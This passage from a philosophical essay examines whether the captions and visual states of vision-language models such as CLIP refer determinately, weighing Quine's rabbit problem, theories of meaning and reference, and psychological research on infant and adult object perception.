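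The bank's programmers trained the network on millions of old cases and the scores human assessors had given them. With other training data, the same program could have predicted people's political affiliation or favourite films. This history could explain why 550 is a credit score, even if it doesn't explain what 13,483 means.

Cappelen and Dever favour an externalist explanation of this kind, which they reach by removing the specifically human features from existing theories. They suggest that a system can denote the object that is the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. This works well for a name like "Obama", but "rabbit" raises the earlier problem that causes do not distinguish rabbits from their stages and parts. An argument based on community use seems more likely to distinguish them.

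The intentions of the people who build a model could also help determine what its words refer to, though Koch mentions these people only to explain why models continue human practices. Suppose engineers replace "rabbit" with "hare" in every caption before training, and the model then describes the white rabbit as a hare. If the engineers have stipulated that "hare" stands for rabbits, the caption may be true in their private code, though it would be false in English.

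However, designers' intentions are too general to settle what every output word refers to. The engineers behind an ordinary VLM may intend its output to be English, but they have no intentions about a caption the model will produce next year from a photograph they will never see. If that caption contains an ambiguous word or a pronoun, their intentions do not determine which interpretation is correct.

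### The case that captions mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject premise 3. They argue that any string of words has many possible interpretations, that only a speaker's intentions and beliefs can select one, and that language models have neither.

Their main example is "A bat is stuck in the window". Sita says this because she sees something in the window and believes it is a flying mammal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that kind of bat. Most people would still judge that Sita said something false. What "bat" means in her sentence therefore depends on her intention, even when her listeners have good reason to interpret it differently.

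Sita has the intention if her concept of the animal, and not her concept of the equipment, explains why she produced the word "bat", even without a conscious thought. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have even this kind of intention, partly because a model uses the same vector for both senses of "bat".

At most, that is true of the vector that enters the network. As Grindrod explains, attention replaces it with vectors that depend on the surrounding words. In a VLM, the visual tokens also differ between photographs of the two kinds of bat, and they help to cause the output word. A VLM that produces "a bat" from a photograph of the animal therefore has something like Sita's implicit intention, an internal state that distinguishes the two cases and explains the output. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the vectors are open to many interpretations. But a state can distinguish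 flying mammals from sports equipment even if nothing settles whether it is about whole mammals or their temporal stages.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also respond to Mandelkern and Linzen, who argue that speakers can borrow reference just by interacting with a community. In a version of Mandelkern and Linzen's example, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing else about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that she refers to Peano, but say that she does so because she implicitly defers to the website's author. They argue that a model cannot defer in this way.

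Deference to a community also does not determine which person a shared name refers to. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If Muhammad Ali was the main source of the name in the training data, then on a purely causal view a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to Ali.

This objection is strong for shared names but weaker for "rabbit" in "a white rabbit on a lawn". The word has other established uses, such as the Volkswagen model, but the rest of the caption and the photograph both fit the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that such clues only help readers choose a useful interpretation. They call the result "ersatz meaning", because readers in effect pretend that a competent speaker produced the words, as they might with an ant's trail that happened to spell a sentence. But the model is less like the ant than this comparison implies, because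 it learned the pattern from people who used it meaningfully.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of a book is meaningful, because the copier preserves the meaning of the original. They deny that language models preserve meaning in this way. They imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If the community's texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would learn the same weights and produce the same outputs as one trained on English. They conclude that the outputs are not causally sensitive to meaning.

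But a photocopier isn't sensitive to meaning either. It would make identical marks whether the original was in English or in English*, and the copies would differ in meaning only because the originals did. A defender of Koch can say the same about the two models. Unlike photocopiers, language models produce new sentences, so the defender must also claim that words keep their meanings in new combinations. People's words do this all the time, though Hattiangadi and Schoubye would attribute that to people's intentions.

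Photographs change the English* argument. If "rabbit" in English* applied to fire engines, people would use it to caption photographs of fire engines, and a VLM would learn different weights than it would from English. But if "rabbit" applied to undetached rabbit parts, and words such as "same" and "two" changed to match, the photographs and captions could stay the same. The VLM would then learn the same weights from both languages, so any difference in reference would have to come from the communities that speak them.

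### If Quine is right about English

Premise 2 assumes that communities can differ in this way, but Quine denied that they can. If nothing settles whether English speakers' word "rabbit" applies to rabbits or to rabbit stages, a model cannot inherit a more determinate reference from a chain of those speakers.

Kripke's account of kind words doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the first person to use the word pointed at an animal and announced that "rabbit" would cover everything of the same kind. The pointing doesn't settle whether the speaker is picking out the animal, a stage of it or a part of it, and these belong to different kinds. Philosophers call this the qua problem. Thinking about whole animals would settle it, but only if the speaker's thought already had determinate content. Fodor's test for thoughts provides some evidence that the thought isn't about parts, but almost none that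 it isn't about stages.

One response is to accept that the word inherits the indeterminacy. Green holds that people should tolerate some indeterminate reference anyway, and requires only that a model's words refer at least as determinately as ours. On this view, "rabbit" in a caption means whatever it means when a person says it, which is all that most users need. But part 2 of the claim, that the word applies to rabbits and nothing else, would be false.

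The other response is to reject Quine's conclusion about English, but some ways of doing this would also make the vectors determinate. David Lewis, for example, proposed that words tend to refer to the more natural candidates. If rabbits are more natural than rabbit stages, that is a reason to think that English speakers refer to rabbits, and an equally good reason to think that the rabbit direction in CLIP is about rabbits. This would preserve part 2 but require giving up part 1.

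To keep both parts, a defender needs a reason that applies to speakers but not to the encoder. One candidate is that people, unlike an encoder, feed the same rabbit every day and argue about who owns it. But a Quinean can redescribe these activities as dealings with successive stages of one animal, and Williams found that stage theory fits nearly everything speakers say. So premise 2 is the hardest of the four to defend, and its defence must come from the philosophy of human language.

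### The rabbit on the left

Suppose a photograph shows Clover on the left and another rabbit, Thistle, on the right, and the model produces "The rabbit on the left is eating." English usage gives "rabbit" and "left" their meanings, but it can't connect "the rabbit on the left" with Clover, whom hardly any English speakers have heard of. Something about this occasion must make that connection.

The photograph itself may be enough to determine what the phrase refers to, although the visual state seems the more obvious candidate. The user asked about this photograph, so the phrase refers to whichever rabbit is on the left in it. Suppose the model produced the sentence because of visual tokens from Thistle's part of the image, and only Thistle is eating. The phrase would still refer to Clover, and the sentence would be false, just as "deerhound" does not apply to wolfhounds merely because the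 neighbour was looking at one. In this case, the visual state affects whether the caption is accurate, but not what the phrase refers to.

The visual state may matter more if the user uploads two photographs and asks for a description of either one. The visual tokens that led to the phrase could then determine which photograph it is about.

Pronouns depend even more on the speaker's internal state. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either. They argue that only the speaker's intention can settle what the second sentence means. A VLM could similarly output "The white rabbit is next to the brown one. It is eating." If the model has no relevant intention, they would conclude that nothing settles which rabbit "it" refers to.

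But a VLM also has visual states that led to the words. Researchers could alter the visual tokens over each rabbit in turn and see which change makes the model stop producing "eating". If only changes to the white rabbit's tokens have this effect, there is a good case that "it" refers to the white rabbit. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a speaker's implicit intention consists in a thought explaining what the speaker says. They would deny that the model has the thought, but a visual state would still explain the model's words. The direction that Song and colleagues found, which marks one shape as relevant to a question, is the kind of state that could do this.

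For this purpose, the visual state has to be connected with one animal and not the other. It doesn't have to determine whether its content is the white rabbit, the rabbit's present stage or its ear, because the noun can do that. When someone points and says "that rabbit", the noun likewise establishes that they mean the animal and not its ear. In the caption, "it" gets its noun, "rabbit", from the previous sentence.

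An encoder may fail to distinguish two rabbits, since Singal found that encoders are worse at separating patches from different objects when the objects belong to the same class. If the vectors for two neighbouring rabbits were indistinguishable, there might be no fact about which rabbit "it" referred to.

### From the picture to the word

The philosopher Gottlob Frege distinguished the reference of an expression from its sense, which is the way the expression presents what it refers to. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but someone can understand both without realising this. Paperno has applied the distinction to the inside of VLMs. Similarly, the photograph, the name "Clover" and the phrase "the rabbit on the left" present the same animal in three ways, and a model might handle each of them well without connecting them.

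The connection between pictures and names seems to be weak. A 2025 study compared how well VLMs recalled facts about a thing when given its name and when given an image of it. The average loss with images was 58.95 per cent on the study's measure. This could be because the models fail to recognise what is in the image, or because they recognise it but fail to retrieve the facts they have stored. The loss may be smaller for something as common as a rabbit.

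None of this counts against Koch's account of the word. Martha refers to Obama while knowing almost nothing about him, and a model's "rabbit" could likewise refer to rabbits even if the model recalled few facts about them. The result matters more on Evans's account, where consumers take part in a practice by drawing on the information that goes with a word. A model that has this information but often fails to retrieve it when given a picture takes part more fully when it reads than when it processes images.

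The result also weakens one argument that the visual states are determinate. According to this argument, the rabbit direction gets its content from the word "rabbit" because it leads to the word and, through the word, to everything the model has stored about rabbits. If images often fail to lead to the stored facts, there is less reason to think that the visual states get their content from the word.

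### Which expressions can be determinate

An output word can, without contradiction, refer determinately even if the internal states that cause it have indeterminate content, but different expressions require different things of the visual state. The table is based on the assumption that English words refer determinately, which Quine denied.

| Expression in the output | What could fix its reference | What the visual state must settle |
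| --- | --- | --- |
| "rabbit" | English usage | Nothing |
| "Clover" | The owner's use of the name | Nothing |
| "the rabbit on the left" | English usage and the photograph under discussion | Usually nothing |
| "it", after "rabbit" | English usage, the earlier noun and the visual state | Which animal |
| "that thing" | English usage and the visual state | Which animal, and whether the thing is the animal, a stage or a part |

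Even when the visual state isn't needed to determine what a word refers to, it still affects whether the caption is true. For example, if a picture of a rabbit named Thistle causes a model to output "Clover", the name of another rabbit, the model has applied Clover's name to the wrong rabbit.

"That thing" is the exception, because "thing" applies to an ear and, if rabbit stages exist, to a rabbit stage. If a model produced "that thing is white" without having mentioned a rabbit, the noun would not rule out any of Quine's candidates. The user's question might rule some out. If it did not, any indeterminacy in the visual state would carry over to the output.

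## How human perception differs

When a person points toward a rabbit on the lawn and says "that thing is white", human vision may settle whether they mean the rabbit, its ear or its present stage. If vision does settle this, it probably does so without language, because babies can see a rabbit before they know any words.

Psychologists have good evidence that human vision picks out whole, bounded objects from an early age. Most of them were studying attention or infancy rather than Quine's problem, and they did not test VLMs, so applying their results to either is an extrapolation.

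### Following one end of a moving object

In a multiple-object tracking task, a person watches eight identical squares on a screen. Four light up briefly to mark them as the targets. All eight then move unpredictably for several seconds, and when they stop, the person picks out the targets. Because the squares look the same, the person can do well only by following the targets as they move.

In *What is a visual object?*, Scholl, Pylyshyn and Feldman (2001) joined each target to one of the other squares (the distractors) without changing how the squares moved. In one version, a single line joined the two, like the bar of a dumbbell. In another, two parallel lines made each pair look like a stretched rubber band, and in a third, four lines joined the corners to make a box. People only had to follow the same squares as before, but they found this harder, and in some versions they could no longer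 track several targets.

*Can Attention Be Confined to Just Part of a Moving Object?* (Howe, Incledon and Little, 2012) reports that people identified 92 per cent of the targets when the squares were separate and 84 per cent when they were joined into dumbbells. *Connection-based and object-based grouping in multiple-object tracking* (Van der Hallen, Reusens and colleagues, 2018) gives different figures for the same experiment, with people tracking about three of the four targets when the squares were separate, 2.5 with dumbbells and 1.5 with boxes. Both sets of figures show that joining the squares made the task harder. A line that stops just short of both squares does not make it harder, so clutter on the screen does not explain the effect.

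Another problem with the rubber bands was that they stretched and shrank as the squares moved. VanMarle and Scholl had found that people are bad at tracking objects that do this. Their participants identified 89 per cent of ordinary targets but only 69 per cent of targets that moved like a Slinky spring. Howe and colleagues therefore used pairs of disks that stayed the same distance apart, and accuracy still fell sharply when a bar joined each pair. Making the bars white and the disks black helped, but people still identified only 80 per cent of the targets, compared with 96 per cent without bars.

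These experiments bear on Quine's problem because each target in a dumbbell is an undetached part of a larger object. A photograph of a rabbit does not provide this contrast between part and whole. People are worse at following such parts than separate objects, which suggests that human attention tends to select whole objects. But 80 per cent accuracy is well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so people can follow parts to some extent.

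### What infants treat as one object

Spelke's *Principles of Object Perception* (1990) describes an experiment she ran with Philip Kellman. Four-month-olds watched a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. The researchers repeated the display until the infants looked at it for only half as long as at first. They then removed the block and showed either a complete rod or two pieces with a gap between them. Infants who have grown used to one display look longer at a new one the more it seems to differ.

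When the ends of the rod had moved together behind the block, the infants looked longer at the two pieces, which suggests they had perceived one connected rod. The result held even when the visible ends differed in colour and texture. When the rod had been still, the infants looked equally long at both displays. Spelke writes that their perception in this case "appeared to be indeterminate between a connected object and two object fragments".

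The infants' visual state may have had determinate but unspecific content, which included the two visible ends and left out whatever was behind the block. If so, this is not indeterminacy in the strict sense.

Other experiments tested where infants perceive the boundary between two objects. Infants a few months old perceived two touching objects as separate if one moved relative to the other. But three-month-olds perceived two stationary, touching objects as one unit, even when the objects differed in colour, texture and shape. Adults used all these differences to tell the objects apart.

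Spelke concludes that infants divide a scene into things that move as connected wholes, move separately from one another, tend to keep their size and shape, and affect one another only on contact. On her account, the visual system finds such objects before it recognises what kinds they are. An infant might therefore see a rabbit as one object without seeing it as a rabbit.

Fei Xu and Susan Carey (1996) found that infants begin to use kinds to work out how many objects there are towards the end of their first year. A toy came out from one side of a screen and went back, and then a different kind of toy did the same on the other side. When the researchers removed the screen, twelve-month-olds looked longer if there was only one toy, as though they had expected two. Ten-month-olds did so only if they had earlier seen both toys at the same time.

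### Carey and Burge against Quine

Quine thought that a child begins to refer to single rabbits only after mastering plurals, numerals and words like "same". Carey, in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), uses the infant studies to argue against this order. Infants distinguish one object from two before they can use any of those words, so a child who learns "rabbit" can attach the word to objects they already represent.

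Tyler Burge argues in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that, contrary to Quine and many other philosophers, perceiving a body does not require the ability to think about what makes it the same body from one moment to the next. Burge emphasises perceptual constancies instead. For example, a rabbit that hops away looks about the same size to us, although its image on the retina shrinks. A visual state that stays the same while the image changes is more plausibly about the rabbit's size than the image's size.

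Burge also thinks that the science of perception is a guide to what perceptual states represent. Psychologists explain what animals do by saying that the animals perceive bodies, and these explanations do not need to mention undetached parts or temporal stages.

Hill (2022) argues in *Perceptual Experience* that psychologists need the notion of representation as well as that of information. Someone looking at an apple tree sees the tree and not its image on the retina, although the visual state carries information about both of these causes. His argument starts from the fact that people see trees. A similar argument about a VLM could not start from the premise that its vectors are about trees, because that is what the argument would have to establish.

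One objection to Carey and Burge is that tracking an object does not show what a state represents. Philosophers debated this in the comments on Gualtiero's blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, where Frances Egan raised Quine's problem using cows instead of rabbits. Eric Thomson suggested that the brain's tracking system might solve part of the problem. If researchers found nodes in the brain that each attach to one object, then during a film of two rabbit parts coming together, two nodes should be active while the parts are separate and only one after they join. Josh Weisberg doubted that this would be enough, because the visual system doesn't seem to distinguish a rabbit from a collection of undetached rabbit parts.

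The evidence counts against the view that such a state is about a single part, such as an ear. But Weisberg seems right about collections, because a collection of all an animal's parts has the same boundaries as the animal. Stages are no easier to rule out, because an infant who is surprised that a toy has vanished might equally be surprised that a series of toy stages has ended.

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, who helped to devise the tracking task, thought that the visual system follows each target with an index, which works like a pointing finger. In *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking* (2004), he reported that people who had tracked targets successfully were poor at recalling which target was which. This fits the idea of an index that picks something out without describing it. But as Quine's example of the linguist illustrates, pointing does not settle the division of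 reference.

Dan Ryder gave Egan a different answer in the same discussion. He argued that the tracking system's function is to track objects because natural selection favoured it for doing so, and the most natural explanation of this mentions objects, not their undetached parts. Likewise, we say that protons attract electrons, not that undetached parts of protons do. Ryder expected critics to say that this begs the question. He replied that anyone who denies that some explanations are more natural than others is challenging far more than theories of content.

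Ryder's argument applies only partly to VLMs. If whole objects more naturally explain what an encoder's states do, that is a reason to interpret the states as representing whole objects. But CLIP's training selected states for matching images with captions, not for tracking objects, so it remains unclear whether the states represent the objects or the captions.

### Five differences from a VLM

People can track objects that go out of sight, whereas a VLM that receives a single photograph has nothing to track through time. In *Tracking Items Through Occlusion* (Scholl and Pylyshyn, 1999), people tracked items that passed behind barriers about as well as items that stayed visible, as long as the items disappeared and reappeared gradually at an edge. Items that shrank to nothing and then grew back were harder to track.

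The human visual system can track objects through occlusion, which makes its states less likely to be about patterns of light. While a rabbit is behind a hedge, no rabbit-shaped pattern reaches the eye, yet the visual system keeps track of where the rabbit is. One reason to interpret an encoder's states as being about rabbit stages is that the encoder has only received images of single instants. That reason does not apply to a system that tracks objects over time, but the system's states could still be about stages, because it might be linking stages of the same animal.

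A model that processes video also receives many successive images of the same rabbit, so this difference is not one of principle. Meta's SAM 2 (2024), which marks out objects in videos, stores information from earlier frames and can use it to find an object again after it has been hidden. Video also contains the common motion that Spelke's infants relied on. A photograph lacks this motion, as the stationary rod did, but an encoder trained on millions of photographs can learn to use colour and texture, as adults do.

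The second difference is that people can act on what they see. Some experiments that Spelke reviews used infants' reaching to find out which parts of a display the infants treated as one object. A person can pick up a rabbit but not its image on the retina. So if the content of a perception depends on what makes actions succeed, the ability to act is a reason to think that the perception represents the rabbit rather than the retinal image.

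But action leaves other candidate contents open. Ken Aizawa suggested in the discussion of Gualtiero's post that primates might find fruit by representing red, roundish things, which are usually fruit. And anyone who picks up a rabbit also picks up its undetached parts. The ability to act isn't a difference in principle either, because some VLMs already control robots. Whether a robot's actions help determine the content of its visual states depends on whether their success or failure changes those states in training.

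People can also take a second look. Someone who thinks there is a rabbit on the lawn might walk round it, find a cardboard cut-out and decide they were wrong. This helps with the disjunction problem of determining which responses count as errors. If the person had only been trying to detect rabbit-shaped surfaces, their first response would have been correct.

A user can give a VLM a second photograph, but the model then has to recognize that both show the same thing, which CLIP's contrastive objective does not directly reward. A robot could move its camera and look again without a user's help. If training rewarded the robot for correcting its first answer, there would be a better case that its earlier state misrepresented a rabbit.

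People looking at an ambiguous drawing such as the duck-rabbit usually see one reading at a time. Agate found that duck features and rabbit features were both active in CLIP for the same drawing. An encoder like CLIP also computes the same vectors every time it receives the same image, so its state cannot alternate while the drawing stays the same.

Alternation between "duck" and "rabbit" suggests that the human visual system treats the two readings as incompatible. Fodor's test similarly requires the thinker to reject the idea that one thing is both a rabbit and an ear. Alternation may also give the visual state one definite content at each moment. But no drawing seems to alternate between looking like a rabbit and looking like undetached rabbit parts, so alternation doesn't help distinguish those two contents. Encoders that process each image only once cannot, in principle, alternate, but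 engineers could build a network with feedback in which two readings suppress each other in turn.

The last difference is that infants perceive objects before they understand words, whereas CLIP's image encoder learns from captions throughout its training. The captions might make the encoder's states more determinate. If English speakers use "rabbit" for whole rabbits, a state selected for matching that word might also represent whole rabbits, but its determinacy would then come from the word.

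Language also affects human perception early. Xu (2002) found that nine-month-olds expected two toys behind a screen if they heard a different name for each toy as it appeared. Some encoders, such as DINOv2, learn without captions. The influence of language is therefore not a difference of principle between people and machines, but the argument from infants applies less well to CLIP, which learns from captions, than to DINOv2.

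Captions also affect which categories an encoder distinguishes. Müller (2005), in *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision*, discusses Fodor's early suggestion that the human visual system itself identifies things as dogs, because "dog" is the most abstract category whose members still look alike. Hilary Putnam saw no principled limit to such categories, and Müller asks why they would not include "my king is in check". For CLIP, training partly determines the categories, because it favors distinctions that help the encoder match images with their captions. These might include distinctions between chess positions.

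### Is human vision only a set of pictures?

Human vision may be more like a vision encoder than these comparisons suggest. Fodor thought that early visual representations are icons, which work like pictures. Burnston (2020), in *Fodor on imagistic mental representations*, explains why Fodor doubted that icons could express thoughts. The sentence "John is tall" attributes one property to John, whereas a picture of a tall man also shows his build and whether he is standing or lying down, and nothing in it singles out his height. Unlike a sentence, a picture also has no privileged division into parts.

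Fodor concluded that an icon has determinate content only when someone uses it "under a description". In his later work, he held that visual icons, like photographs, register properties such as shape and colour, but not that something is an animal. An icon can then trigger a concept like CAT without any inference.

If Fodor is right, people are much like VLMs as the claim describes them, because their early visual states lack determinate content but trigger concepts that have it. His test for RABBIT would not apply to human vision, just as it would not apply to an encoder that could not combine predicates. CLIP's vectors may represent more than Fodor's icons do, since researchers can often extract object names from the vectors after LLaVA processes them.

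Ned Block's *The Border between Seeing and Thinking* also argues that perception is iconic, nonconceptual and nonpropositional. A nonconceptual state can still have content. Heck's *Are There Different Kinds of Content?* (2007) argues that perceptions can have rational relations to beliefs even if only the beliefs have conceptual content. Seeing the rabbit could give someone a reason to believe that it is white even if their visual state contains nothing like the predicate "white".

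Burnston thinks that Fodor gives concepts too large a role. He cites an experiment by Schyns and Rodet in which one group learned to recognise feature X before the combination XY, and another group learned the combination first. He takes this and similar research to show that people learn new visual representations that are not made up of predicates, and that these directly affect how they classify things. If so, human vision contributes to categories without combining predicates, much as a vision encoder might.

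Burge agrees that perception is not propositional, but he gives it a structure that Fodor's icons lack. For Burge, a perceptual state is more like the phrase "that white body" than the sentence "That body is white". It picks out a particular thing and attributes properties to it, and it is inaccurate if the thing lacks them. In this example, the same thing has to be both white and a body, so the state meets much of what Fodor's test requires of combined predicates.

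In the case of the brown rabbit with a white foot, attributing whiteness is correct if the state picks out the foot and mistaken if it picks out the rabbit. Burge's structure accounts for how picking something out combines with attributing a property to it, but something else has to determine whether the state picks out the rabbit or its foot.

Pylyshyn's indexes might help explain how the human visual system keeps track of what it has picked out. Scholl and Pylyshyn report his argument that the system must refer to several objects at once before it can detect even a simple relation among them, such as one being inside another. An index would play the same role as the symbol A in Fodor's test, where two predicates have to apply to the same thing.

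It is less clear how icons could individuate objects. Fodor denied that they can, and Raftopoulos (2020), in *Object individuation by iconic content*, asks how an iconic representation can represent the number of things in a scene. His later paper on compositionality mentions the idea that perceivers create an "object file" for each thing they see, so that the number of files matches the number of things. CLIP has a fixed number of patch vectors however many rabbits are in the photograph. It encodes some information about which patches belong together, but this is not obviously the same as having a file for each rabbit.

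### Consciousness as the source of content

Some philosophers hold that content ultimately comes from consciousness, a view known as phenomenal intentionality. On this view, what a conscious state represents depends on what it is like to be in that state. One argument for it is that the causes, functions and structure other theories appeal to do not seem to settle whether a thought is about a rabbit or its undetached parts, yet a person thinking about a rabbit seems to know which it is. Proponents conclude that something else must settle the content, and that consciousness is the obvious candidate.

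A commenter on Gualtiero's post mentions that Terence Horgan and colleagues use an argument of this kind. In the same discussion, Nick Georgalis says it is evident from our own case that a representation can be of one particular thing, and that causal theories cannot explain how.

If phenomenal intentionality is correct and VLMs are not conscious, their visual states have no determinate content of their own. Adding video, a robot body or better training would not change this unless it also made the system conscious. The word "rabbit" in a caption could still refer determinately, because conscious speakers gave it its meaning. The view therefore gives a defender of both parts 1 and 2 of the claim the source of determinate content they need, one that speakers have and the encoder lacks. But the defence would depend on VLMs not being conscious, and researchers have no agreed way to test for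 that.

The main objection is that experience does not seem to distinguish Quine's candidates. Thomson asks whether you would notice if someone replaced your perception of a rabbit with a perception of undetached rabbit parts. Presumably you would not, since both would look the same. Defenders can reply that the difference lies in conscious thought, not vision, because thinking of something as a rabbit feels different from thinking of it as a collection of parts. Whether thoughts have such a distinctive feel is controversial. If the difference lies only in thought, human vision alone may leave the division of reference as open as an encoder does.

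The argument from the failure of other theories is also weaker than it looks. The commenter who mentions Horgan thinks those failures are some evidence, but not much by themselves. A Quinean would deny that people's thoughts are determinate.

Unconscious perception is a further difficulty for the view that only consciousness makes content determinate. Müller gives the example of people with blindsight, who can identify objects and act on what they perceive without being aware of doing so. On this view, the visual states that guide these actions are not determinately about the objects. Defenders could accept this, or say that the states get determinate content from their connections with the person's conscious states. The second answer makes it harder to rule out determinate content in VLMs completely, because their states are also connected, though much more loosely, to conscious people.
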